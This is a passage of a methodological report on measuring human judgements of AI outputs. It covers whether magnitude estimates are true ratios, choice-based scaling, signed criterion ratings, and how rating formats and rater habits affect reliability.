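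Weskott and Fanselow measured how informative each method was by the share of the variation in scores that word order explained. If magnitude estimation picked up more detail about acceptability, its share should have been larger than the other methods'. In the first experiment, the share was between 95 and 98 percent for every method. Across all three experiments, they found the methods largely equivalent, except that magnitude estimates sometimes contained extra variation unrelated to the sentences' grammar.

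Yes-or-no judgements can perform this well because the researcher averages many of them. If 30 of 48 people accept one sentence and 40 accept another, the averages are graded even though each answer was only yes or no. But when these judgements already explain 95 percent of the variation, a better method can explain only slightly more, so the first experiment provides little evidence about subtler contrasts.

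### One operation or two

The failure with sentences suggests that people asked for ratios may be doing something else. This question was already open before Stevens. In 1872 the Belgian physicist Plateau described an experiment in which eight artists painted a grey midway between a black disk and a white one. Their greys were almost identical. Plateau assumed that each artist had made the ratio of white to grey equal to the ratio of grey to black, and derived a power law from that. But the artists could just as well have made the differences equal, and Plateau admitted in a footnote that he had assumed ratios only because he found them more reasonable.

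One way to test whether people judge ratios is to ask them to judge both ratios and differences. If two tones have loudness 1 and 9, the tone between them that makes equal ratios has loudness 3, and the one that makes equal differences has loudness 5. Wendell Garner gave 18 listeners both tasks in 1954, and 13 of them set the same tone for both. Warren Torgerson concluded in 1961 that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, and give the same judgement whether an experimenter calls it a ratio or a difference.

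Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues designed a stricter test, in which people compare pairs of weights and both weights vary. If one weight is fixed, the ratios and differences always have the same order, so the experiment can't show which one people are judging. When both vary, a pair with perceived heaviness 6 and 4 has a larger difference than a pair with 2 and 1 (2 against 1), but a smaller ratio (1.5 against 2). People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore rank these pairs differently under the two instructions. According to Ellermeier and Faulhammer, studies of most sensations, including loudness and heaviness, suggest that people use a single operation for both tasks.

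Birnbaum argued that this operation is subtraction. It may seem odd that subtraction could produce numbers that look like ratios, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that two impressions are s₁ and s₂, and that a rater asked for their ratio reports e raised to the power of their difference. Then

e^(s₁ − s₂) = e^(s₁) / e^(s₂)

A researcher who sees only these reports will find that they fit a ratio model perfectly, with e^s as the perceived magnitude.

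The commutativity found in loudness judgements is also as compatible with adding as with multiplying. If "twice as loud" means three steps up and "three times as loud" means five steps up, applying both raises the loudness by eight steps in either order.

Rule and Curtis questioned the single-operation theory. They generated artificial data with two operations and argued that an analyst could wrongly find only one. Birnbaum (1980) reports the reply from Veit, whose experiment they were criticizing. Veit had not used the analysis that Rule and Curtis applied, and Veit's own procedure correctly detected both operations in their artificial data. Their data also did not resemble Veit's results closely enough. The simulation seems weak as a criticism of Veit's experiment, but it is a fair warning about the analysis they used.

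A stronger reply is that there are exceptions. Five of Garner's 18 listeners did set different tones, and Ellermeier and Faulhammer cite reports of people using two operations, including one report about distances between places on a mental map. People may find ratios of distances easier to judge because zero distance is obvious.

In 2003 Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann also tested the theory by mixing the two instructions. If listeners were really multiplying and adding, the order would matter. Starting from 10, multiplying by 3 and then adding 5 gives 35, but adding 5 first and then multiplying by 3 gives 45. Six listeners made a tone two or three times as loud and raised its loudness by the difference between two other tones, in both orders. Four of them reached the same tone either way, as if both instructions called for the same kind of step. Six listeners are too few to show how common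 it is for the order to matter.

If raters of AI outputs behave like most of these listeners, a rater asked how many times clearer one answer is than another may really be reporting the difference in clarity. The logarithms of the raters' magnitude estimates might then form an interval scale, but the loudness results count against this too. Because log 6 = log 2 + log 3, the listeners' step for "six" should have equalled their steps for "two" and "three" combined, but it was shorter.

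### True zeros and neutral points

Ratio judgements also need a zero point. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that people may fail to judge ratios of acceptability because it is unclear what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. The quality of AI outputs raises the same difficulty. A confident reply that is wrong can be worse than a blank one, so a blank reply is not clearly the zero point. For helpfulness, an obvious zero is a reply that leaves the user no better or worse off, which would put misleading replies below zero. Harm seems to have a clearer zero because some outputs do no harm, though a reply that talks someone out of a dangerous plan would arguably fall below it.

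Several of these candidates are neutral points, where good turns into bad, but a neutral point need not be a true zero. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, an important boundary, yet Celsius is only an interval scale. The zero of a bank balance is both a neutral point and a true zero, because it separates savings from debt and a debt of 200 dollars is twice a debt of 100.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI dataset built on signed ratings. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four chatbot replies to a prompt, then used a scale from −10 to 10 only to rate criteria for a good reply. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the reply should give arguments on both sides. A positive rating meant the chatbot should do this, a negative rating meant it should avoid it, and the size of the rating showed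 how much the participant cared.

A rating of 0 means that the participant doesn't care either way. It is arguably a true zero, because nobody can care less than that. But a participant who rates one criterion 8 and another 4 doesn't necessarily care twice as much about the first. The instructions didn't ask for ratios, and someone who has already given one criterion 10 can't show that another matters twice as much.

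The scoring method relies on this zero. For the full dataset, Hitzig and colleagues take each criterion that a reply meets and multiply its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add these products and divide the sum by the highest total a reply could achieve. Suppose that equal numbers of people rated four criteria, with averages of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Reply A meets the first three and reply B meets only the last, so B wins by 4 to 3. If participants were really indifferent at −1 instead of 0, every rating should be one point higher, and A would win by 6 to 5. Doubling all the ratings would change nothing, so the ranking depends on where the zero is but not on the size of the unit.

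Averaging signed ratings also hides disagreement. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, the average is 0, the same as if all of them were indifferent to it.

Hitzig and colleagues built a simpler version that keeps four compatible, highly rated criteria for most prompts and counts how many of them a reply meets. In a follow-up study, they compared both scores with people's collective ranking of new replies. The full scores matched that ranking for 75 percent of the pairs of replies, and the simple count matched it for 76 percent. The ratings helped select the four criteria, but their exact sizes seem to have added little beyond that.

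### Ratios from choices

Researchers can also look for a ratio scale without asking anyone for a number. In the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive value u, and the probability that people choose A over B is

P(A over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

If A has the value 3 and B has the value 1, people choose A 75 percent of the time. Values of 30 and 10 predict the same 75 percent, but values of 4 and 2 predict 67 percent. We can therefore multiply all the values by a constant without changing the predictions, but we can't add a constant to them. This means that choice data determine the values except for their unit, just as with a ratio scale.

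Choice data can also show that the model is wrong, which is its main advantage over trusting people's numbers. In the model, the odds of choosing A over B are u(A)/u(B), so these odds should multiply across pairs. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. This is like Narens's second condition, but with observed choices instead of number words.

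Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, tested the model on liking. In their first experiment, 145 people saw 20 abstract paintings in all 190 possible pairs and chose the one they liked better in each. They also rated each painting from −10 (totally dislike) to 10 (totally like) before and after making these choices. Kattner and Gast removed one person who seemed to choose at random, and the model fitted the remaining choices well (p = 0.63, where a low value would mean a poor fit). The favourite painting had a value 16.6 times that of the least liked.

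In the second experiment, 197 people did the same with 20 photographs of faces, and the model did not fit their choices (p = 0.003). It fitted adequately once Kattner and Gast added the gender of the face as a separate feature (p = 0.08). The original model also fitted well when they analysed male and female participants separately, because the two groups had somewhat different preferences. People who rate chatbot replies may also differ, with some choosing for accuracy and others for warmth, so a single set of values may not describe them all.

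The logarithm of the derived values explained at least 89 percent of the variation in people's direct ratings in both experiments. Equal steps on the rating scale therefore matched equal ratios of the derived values. For the faces, doubling the derived value added about 1.2 points to the ratings of people who rated before making their choices and about 1.7 points for those who only rated afterwards, so one group's conversion couldn't be reused for the other.

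The same curves show that a neutral point can be far from a true zero. On the derived scale, a face would have a value of zero only if nobody ever chose it over any other face. A neutral rating of 0 corresponded to a value 3.9 times that of the least liked face in the first group and 2.5 times in the second.

Kattner and Gast's ratio of 16.6 between the favourite and the least liked painting reflects how many people preferred the favourite. Of 144 people, 137 did, and odds of 16.6 to 1 predict about 136. Pooled choices can't show how strongly any of them felt, so they don't quite support Kattner and Gast's reading that people liked one painting more than 16 times as much as the other. If every participant had preferred the same painting, even slightly, the estimated ratio would have grown without limit.

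The ratio also depends on the form of the model. Let v be the square root of u, and suppose that the probability of choosing A is v(A)² / (v(A)² + v(B)²). This rule makes the same predictions, but the favourite is only 4.1 times as liked as the least liked painting. The values are unique up to a unit only for a given rule connecting them to choices. It is safer to report them as odds of being chosen, which need no assumption about how much anyone likes anything.

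### Uses that do not need ratios

Narens thinks the link between number words and the ratios they name is probably of little value to basic psychophysics, though it may still matter in applied work where people need to communicate how strong something seems. For ratings of AI outputs, its importance depends on whether a conclusion relies on the ratios.

Many conclusions depend only on the order of the ratings. If nearly every rater gives answer C a higher number than answer B, then C seemed better to them, whatever rule they used to choose their numbers. Magnitude estimates can also show whether a change to a system made a noticeable difference, as they did for German word order, and companies can still use them for prediction. Ranking systems by their geometric means is riskier, because when raters disagree about which system is better, a different increasing transformation of the estimates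 can reverse the order of two geometric means, just as relabelling a category could reverse the order of two means on a four-point scale.

Researchers can learn slightly more than order from loudness judgements. "Twice as loud" seems to stand for the same ratio at different levels, so if listeners call the louder tone in each of two pairs twice as loud, a researcher can treat the pairs as equally far apart. Nobody has shown the same consistency for judgements of text quality, and the results for sentences suggest that it might not hold.

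Magnitude estimates don't justify claims that raters perceived an output as "twice as natural" or "30 percent less harmful", or calculations that combine ratings with ratio quantities such as money. Suppose one system scores 80 and costs 2 dollars per task, while another scores 50 and costs 1 dollar. The cheaper system appears to offer better value, at 50 points per dollar against 40. But if perceived quality grows as the square of the reported number, the value per dollar is 2,500 for the cheaper system and 3,200 for the more expensive one. The ranking reverses even though every rater's order of preference is the same.

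## Which rating format gives the most reliable scores for AI outputs?

Magnitude estimates may not be ratios, but they could still be more reliable than category ratings. If so, a company that only wants to rank its systems could use fewer raters. Researchers have compared formats directly since at least 2011, and no format has been the most reliable in every study. Magnitude estimation with a reference item was more reliable in two experiments on machine-written text, and best-worst choice was more reliable for rating the emotional tone of words and short phrases. In a 2024 study of product reviews, a slider and a seven-point scale were equally reliable. Asking each question in a separate task sometimes affected reliability more than changing the format did.

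### RankME and its ingredients

In 2011 Anja Belz and Eric Kow ran six experiments comparing discrete and continuous scales for judging computer-generated language. Raters strongly preferred the continuous scales, which don't require them to round an opinion that falls between two points. In *RankME* (2018), Novikova, Dušek and Rieser tested whether raters would agree more if they also compared outputs with one another.

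Three programs turned lists of facts, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into sentences. Crowd workers judged 100 outputs from each program, with three workers per output, for naturalness, informativeness (whether the sentence gave all the useful facts) and overall quality. Some used a six-point category rating. Others used plain magnitude estimation, giving each output a number relative to a reference sentence with a fixed value. In RankME, workers gave numbers in the same way but rated the competing outputs against each other. The table shows the ICCs when workers rated each criterion in a separate task.

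| Format | Open-ended numbers | Reference item | Outputs together | Naturalness | Quality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rating | no | no | no | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Plain magnitude estimation | yes | yes | no | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| RankME | yes | yes | yes | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The Spearman-Brown formula can convert these gains into equivalent increases in the number of raters. For quality, moving from category ratings to plain magnitude estimation raised the ICC as much as using 2.2 times as many raters would have, and showing the outputs together was equivalent to a further 1.4-fold increase. For naturalness the factors were 2.7 and 2.0, though the first is uncertain because the ICC of 0.12 was not statistically significant. The ICC for informativeness hardly changed, probably because raters can check a sentence against a list of facts whatever scale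 they use.

Showing the outputs together therefore seems to have helped. The open-ended numbers and the reference item produced a larger gain, but the experiment added both at once, so their effects can't be separated. No group gave category ratings to outputs shown together, so it's also unclear whether people need magnitude estimation to benefit from comparing outputs.

The open-ended numbers may not have been essential. Novikova and colleagues also ranked the programs with TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates each competitor's ability and revises the estimate after each result. They gave it only wins, losses and ties, so scores of 110 and 100 from a worker counted the same as scores of 300 and 100. The rankings matched those from the full numbers on all three criteria. This is a weak test because there were only three programs to rank, but it suggests that the rankings depended mostly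 on which outputs workers scored higher, rather than on how much higher.

Asking the questions in separate tasks improved the reliability of quality ratings more than changing the format did. When workers answered all three questions in one task, the ICC for quality was only 0.10 with RankME and 0.02 with category ratings, compared with 0.68 and 0.41 in separate tasks. Category ratings of naturalness and quality had a correlation of 0.54 in the combined task and −0.01 in separate ones, so workers in the combined task had probably let one impression influence several answers. Magnitude estimation wasn't always more reliable than category ratings, which had an ICC of 0.93 for informativeness in the combined task, against 0.72 for RankME and 0.59 for plain magnitude estimation.

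The E2E challenge, a competition for programs that write sentences from lists of facts, soon used RankME on a larger scale. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes how crowd workers compared 20 entries and a baseline by scoring five outputs for the same facts at a time, with ties allowed. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 of these five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. Each ranking contains ten pairs, which makes about 42,000 comparisons for naturalness and 30,000 for quality. TrueSkill found a clear winner on each criterion, but it could not separate the next 13 systems for naturalness or the next 11 for quality. Because TrueSkill uses only the order of the workers' scores, their sizes again had no effect on the final results.

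### Changing the reference value

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested whether the value of the reference item matters. They took 50 conversations from Reddit and had three language models write replies. Four groups of 40 crowd workers then judged the replies for readability and coherence, each group with a different format:

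- The first group gave category ratings from 1 to 6.
- The second gave magnitude estimates from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply that always had the value 100.
- The third did the same, but the value of the human reply changed from one conversation to the next, because an automatic measure of readability or coherence supplied it.
- The fourth ranked the three replies from best to worst.

Santhanam and Shaikh report ICCs both for consistency and for absolute agreement, which rater strictness lowers.

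| Format | Readability, consistency | Readability, absolute | Coherence, consistency | Coherence, absolute | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category rating | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 33 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference always 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Magnitude estimation, changing reference | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 43 |
| Best-worst ranking | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.5 |

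They concluded that category ratings were the least reliable. That is true for absolute agreement, but the comparison with ranking is unfair on that measure. Everyone who ranks three replies gives one first, one second and one third place, so no rater can be stricter than another, and the ICCs for absolute agreement and consistency have to be equal. On consistency, category ratings tied with ranking for readability and were slightly ahead for coherence.

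Magnitude estimation did much better with a constant reference than with a changing one. Raters whose reference is always 100 can learn what 80 or 120 means, whereas raters with a changing reference have to start again with every conversation. With a changing reference, magnitude estimation was slightly less consistent than category rating for coherence. The ranking group also saw the replies together and did no better than the category group, so a side-by-side display isn't enough. A constant reference item is the most likely main cause of the gains in both studies, but neither study tested it alone. A direct test would compare category raters who have a reference item with category raters who have none.

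Raters agreed closely when they used magnitude estimation, but they may not have fully separated readability from coherence. The correlation between the two was 0.79 with the constant reference and 0.77 with the changing one, compared with 0.5 for ranking and only 0.1 for category ratings. A readable reply can wander off the topic, so raters who separate the two qualities should sometimes score them very differently. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. If they are right, the magnitude estimates reliably measured something less specific than readability or coherence. The ICC of 0.95 also needs caution because Santhanam and Shaikh mark it as not statistically significant, which is hard to understand for such a high value from 40 raters.

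### Relevance judgements for search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines also need people to judge how relevant a document is to a query. Roitero, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, compared crowd workers' judgements on scales with 2, 4 and 100 levels and by magnitude estimation. They also had experts' judgements on the 2- and 4-level scales, so they could compare the workers with experts as well as with each other.

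On a 100-level scale, a rater who gives one document 100 cannot give a later one a higher score, even if it is better. Magnitude estimation avoids this problem, which Roitero (2020) examined in *Cheap IR Evaluation*.

Earlier crowdsourcing experiments had found that magnitude estimates cost about as much to collect as category ratings and, on average, ranked documents in the same order as experts did. But the choice of scale substantially changed which search engines ranked highest. A search engine's score depends on how much more credit it gets for finding a highly relevant document than a slightly relevant one, and people disagreed about the size of that difference. Two formats can therefore produce the same ranking of individual items but different rankings of the systems.

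Coarser scales have advantages too. In a series of crowdsourcing pilots, *Studying topical relevance with evidence-based crowdsourcing* found that workers were more accurate when they made binary judgements, and also when they judged paragraphs instead of whole documents. Part of the advantage of a binary scale may be due to chance, since random guessing is right half the time with two equally common answers but only a quarter of the time with four. This does not affect the result for paragraphs, which suggests that people who rate long AI outputs might agree more if they judged them in parts.

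### Best-worst choice

When a rater picks the best and the worst of four items, the researcher learns the results of five of the six pairwise comparisons. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested how much this helps. They asked crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the category ratings, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst choice, they made twice as many sets of four as there were terms, and ten workers judged each set. Both formats therefore used the same total number of judgements, counting each response to a set of four as one.

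They randomly split each format's judgements into two halves, scored the terms separately from each half and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Over 100 splits, the correlation averaged 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for category ratings. Best-worst choice reached 0.95 with 30 percent as many judgements.

The difference was much larger for difficult phrases:

| Terms | Best-worst choice | Category rating |
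|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Phrases such as "nothing wrong" and "not hurt" are all mildly positive, and people find it hard to distinguish between them consistently on a nine-point scale. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed workers 180 of the terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later, they changed their rating in 37 percent of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. Raters who see two similar phrases side by side don't have to remember where they put the first.

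However, a best-worst judgement takes longer than a category rating, and *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of about 4.5 times as long. If that also held for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's task, best-worst scaling would take 35 percent more time even with 30 percent as many judgements, and its overall advantage would disappear. It would keep its advantage for the mildly positive phrases. By the Spearman-Brown formula, category ratings would need roughly 18 times as many raters to raise their reliability from 0.17 to 0.79 on those phrases, which far exceeds the 4.5-fold difference in time per judgement.

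Kiritchenko and Mohammad's design placed each term in eight different sets of four. This is no burden with terms of two or three words, such as "not hurt", but AI outputs are usually longer, and repeating a page of medical advice that often would be a burden. Best-worst choice is probably most useful for short outputs of similar quality, such as alternative headlines or brief replies, when the researcher only needs their order.

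### Recent comparisons

Han and colleagues wanted a format that would give results as good as best-worst choice at a lower cost. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 100 Amazon product reviews were, with ten judgements per review in each format. One format was a seven-point category rating. Another was a slider with a marker to drag, and a third was a blank line on which the worker clicked. (Han and colleagues reserve the name "visual analogue scale" for the blank line.)

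| Format | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of ten | Correlation with the reviewer's star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point category rating | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Slider with a marker | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.881 |
| Blank line | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.877 |

The seven-point scale and the slider were equally good on all three measures. The blank line did slightly worse, although it avoids a possible bias from where the slider's marker starts. Han and colleagues also tried asking separately about positive and negative feelings, which took longer and lowered the one-rater ICC to between 0.60 and 0.65.

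They preferred the slider because workers were fastest with it and because, with only one judgement per review, it came closest to a ranking built from repeated best-worst choices. To build that ranking, workers compared the reviews with the best and worst of an initial four, which sorted them into three groups. Two more rounds of sorting within each group produced 27 groups in total. The correlation with this ranking shows that a slider can reproduce best-worst results with less work, but not that either method is right. The star ratings are a more independent check, and the slider and the seven-point scale matched them equally well.

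Han and colleagues then used the slider for 8,000 replies in short conversations, most of which chatbots had written. Workers' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3. Correlation is a different measure from the ICC, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the slider, which had worked well for product reviews, clearly worked much less well for conversation. It is easier to tell whether a customer liked a product than whether a reply is good. Han and colleagues tried no other format on the conversations, so we don't know whether another would have done better.

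In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany compared four quantitative formats and two ways of collecting comments. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, answered a question about a page from the institute's intranet. The researchers chose a good and a bad answer from each model, and 20 people judged these eight texts for honesty and comprehensibility, with five people using each format.

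| Format | Average time (minutes) | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point category rating | 26 | Mostly liked the options but disliked scrolling |
| Yes or no for each criterion | 33 | Two of the five wanted answers such as "partly true" |
| Best-worst choice | 38 | Found it hard to choose the best and worst |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | Three of the five found it tedious or exhausting |

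Category ratings were the quickest, and their lead over best-worst choice is larger than the table shows. People who gave category ratings judged each text on ten criteria, making 80 ratings at about 20 seconds each. The best-worst group judged only two criteria but completed 28 pages of four texts each, at about 82 seconds per page. Each best-worst judgement therefore took roughly four times as long as a category rating, close to the figure that Han and colleagues cite.

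GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral's model last overall with every format, but the order of the two models in between changed. With five raters per format, chance may explain this change. It may also explain the estimate by Popp and colleagues that a study of the eight texts would need 13 people with category ratings and 187 with pairwise comparisons. Their experiment provides evidence about time and convenience, but they did not measure reliability, so it can't show which format gives the most repeatable scores.

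It also doesn't establish which format is the most valid. Popp and colleagues found that all four formats agreed well with an automatic measure of each text's similarity to a model answer. But the researchers had used the same measure to select the bad texts, so any format that could tell good texts from bad would have agreed with it.

Their interviews showed that nearly half the participants had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest, a problem that no change of scale would solve. Some thought that honesty depends on an author's intentions, which they had no way of knowing for a language model. Participants also struggled to distinguish between criteria such as readability and fluency. Free-text boxes helped little because participants often left them empty until a supervisor reminded them. Conversations with the supervisor did clear up misunderstandings about the task.

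In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one rating format and varied only its range of numbers. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in a random order. The items included chatbot answers, summaries and possibly toxic statements. Six language models scored the same items.

| Scale | ICC among people | ICC among models | ICC between the people's average and the models' average |
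|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that, of the three scales, 0–5 gives the closest agreement between people and models. The differences are small, though, and the best scale varied between benchmarks. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570) for MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, and on the 0–100 scale (0.928) for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so some of this variation is probably noise.

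The result is also weak evidence about how many options a rater should have, because raters could use fractions on all three scales. They could make a fine distinction by giving 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. Among the human raters, most of the dip at 0–10 came from the six men, whose ICC fell to 0.836 from about 0.90 on the other two scales. The six women's ICC was almost the same on 0–5 and 0–10. A couple of individuals who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have produced this pattern.

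### Agreement figures that cannot be compared

The ICCs of 0.95 for magnitude estimation of dialogue and 0.74 for slider ratings of product reviews are not directly comparable, because the 0.74 is for one rater and the 0.95 appears to be for the average of 40. Santhanam and Shaikh don't say so, but when they split their category raters by speed, the ICCs for readability were 0.58 and 0.61, both below the 0.75 for the whole group. The ICC of an average falls in this way when it covers fewer raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.95 for 40 raters is equivalent to only 0.32 for one.

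Group size also affects one of their conclusions, that workers who finished faster than average agreed more than slower ones in three of the four formats. In the ranking task, the ICC for readability was 0.65 for 24 fast workers and 0.62 for 16 slow ones. The equivalent values for a single rater are 0.07 and 0.09, so the slow workers agreed slightly more. Their other finding, that people who had never rated chatbots agreed more than people who had, still holds after the same conversion for every format except ranking.

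The choice of items matters as much as the number of raters, because a more varied set produces a higher ICC. In Li and colleagues' study, the models had an ICC of 0.944 across all the benchmarks on the 0–5 scale, but only 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for MT-Bench. Human raters had ICCs of 0.930 and 0.899 on those two sets. The models' high overall ICC therefore hid their lower agreement on open-ended writing.

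Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 0.98 is another kind of statistic, a rank correlation between the averages from two halves of the ratings, so it ignores differences in level between the halves. Comparisons of formats are safest within a single study in which the same number of people judged the same items in every format.

The most repeatable format may not be the most accurate. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of human ratings of machine translation, warns that a method that makes a ranking of systems more stable could also move it away from the true one. Showing outputs side by side might do this. If a mediocre answer always appears beside a brilliant one, every rater may mark it down, and they will agree more than if they had judged it alone.

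A category rating or a slider is a sensible default for most AI outputs, with separate tasks for qualities that raters might confuse. A constant reference item is worth trying when agreement is low, and best-worst choice is worth trying when the outputs are short and close in quality. The last two columns of the table show how the formats also differ in what they let raters express.

| Format | Reliability | Rater time | Information about distances | Can raters say that all outputs are bad? |
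|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | More accurate than finer scales in one set of relevance pilots | Slightly longer than category rating for Popp and colleagues | Only from the share of raters who say yes | Yes |
| Category rating | Equal to a slider for Han and colleagues; usually below magnitude estimation for Novikova and colleagues | Shortest for Popp and colleagues | Yes, if the researcher assumes or estimates the size of the steps | Yes |
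| Slider rating | Equal to category rating for product reviews; low for conversation | Shortest for Han and colleagues | Yes, but equal movements may not mean equal differences in quality | Yes |
| Magnitude estimation with a constant reference item | Highest for Santhanam and Shaikh; usually highest for Novikova and colleagues when outputs appeared together | About 30 percent longer than category rating for Santhanam and Shaikh | Yes, but the numbers may not be ratios | Only relative to the reference item, so its quality must be known |
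| Best-worst choice | Higher than category rating for short phrases; no more consistent for dialogue | Roughly four times as long per judgement as category rating | Only from how often raters choose each output | No |
| Pairwise comparison | Not measured in these experiments | Longest for Popp and colleagues | Only from the odds of choosing each output | No, unless the researcher adds a "both are bad" option |

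## How do a rater's habits and the other items in the test change a score?

Raters using the same scale have different habits, such as avoiding its ends, and they adjust their scores to the other items in the test. Either can give the same output a different score.

### Rating habits

In this invented example, seven raters have identical impressions of five chatbot answers and report them on a slider from 0 to 100. The first reports the impressions exactly, and each of the others has a different habit.

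| Rater's habit | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 33 | 48 | 71 | 88 | 50 |
| Strict | 0 | 13 | 28 | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| Lenient | 32 | 53 | 68 | 91 | 100 | 69 |
| Favours the extremes | 0 | 10 | 45 | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| Stays near the middle | 40 | 46 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Uses a narrow range | 70 | 74 | 77 | 82 | 85 | 78 |
| Rounds to favourite numbers | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 50 |

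All seven raters rank the answers in the same order, so an analysis that used only order would find perfect agreement. Averages can mislead, though. If the strict rater judged only one company's chatbot and the lenient rater judged only a rival's identical one, the rival's would score 69 and the first company's 32. When every rater judges both chatbots, strictness shifts both scores by about the same amount and mostly cancels out, but not completely, because a lenient rater can't give more than 100.

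A preference for the extremes doesn't cancel out. A rater with this habit puts 100 points between answers A and E, while a rater who stays near the middle puts only 20. If the two disagree about which chatbot is better, the first has about five times as much influence on the difference between the averages. Rounding matters most in close comparisons, because a rater who rounds both 71 and 78 to 75 removes the difference between them.

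Psychologists call such habits response styles. Most of the evidence that they are stable comes from questionnaires about people's own personality and attitudes. *Validity of Three IRT Models* and *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* both cite research in which a preference for extreme or middle options persisted over time and across questionnaires. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* lists nine styles, including a narrow range of responses, and reports that extreme responding had the largest effects. The list omits rounding, which is common in magnitude estimation. Someone who picks extreme options when describing their own personality may not do the same when judging a chatbot, so we also need evidence from raters of outputs.

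Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, provide some evidence that raters differ in strictness. They studied 3,363 crowd workers who had rated speech clips, and calculated how far each worker's ratings were, on average, above or below those of four others who heard the same clips. Subtracting this gap brought most workers' ratings closer to those of a separate group of raters, so the gap was not only due to which four people they were compared with. But both comparisons used the same clips, so the result doesn't show that a worker who rates one set of clips strictly will do the same with another.

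Groups can differ in strictness as well. *MOS-Bias* (2026) compares men's and women's ratings in BVCC, a large collection of ratings of synthetic speech. Men gave male voices an average of 2.93 and female voices 3.07, while women gave male voices 2.82 and female voices 2.96. Men's averages were 0.11 higher for both kinds of voice, which suggests that the men were more lenient in general, though they might also have noticed fewer flaws.

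Some differences that look like habits come from raters attending to different things. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) had 492 people rate Hindi and Tamil speech from 0 to 100, and found that raters' averages for the same system varied widely. After talking to raters, they suspected that some were listening for rhythm and intonation and others for voice quality or digital noise. They then gave 20 raters in each language a score sheet with separate marks for mispronunciations, unnatural pauses, liveliness and six other features, and combined the marks with a formula. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43 percent in Hindi and 53 percent in Tamil. Combining nine marks would probably reduce the spread even if everyone had been listening for the same things, so we can't attribute the whole drop to clearer criteria.

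### Range-frequency theory

Even a rater with fixed habits may give the same output different scores in different tests. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items in the set, and partly by its rank. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies this range-frequency theory to students' satisfaction with their courses. For an item of quality x in a set of n items,

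R = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (number of items ranked below it) / (n − 1)

The judgement J is a weighted average of the two:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of the range. J also runs from 0 to 1, so the score on a 1 to 5 scale is 1 + 4J.

Suppose a rater gives equal weight to an output's position in the set's quality range and to its percentile. An output with a quality of 80 would score well in a set that runs from 0 to 100, where it is at the 75th percentile, but poorly in a set that runs from 70 to 100, where it is at the 25th percentile.

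| | Set from 0 to 100 | Set from 70 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the range, R | 80/100 = 0.80 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Rank, F | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Judgement, J | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The score can fall even if the range stays the same. If adding excellent outputs to the first set moved this output down to the 25th percentile, J would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525, and the score would be 3.1.

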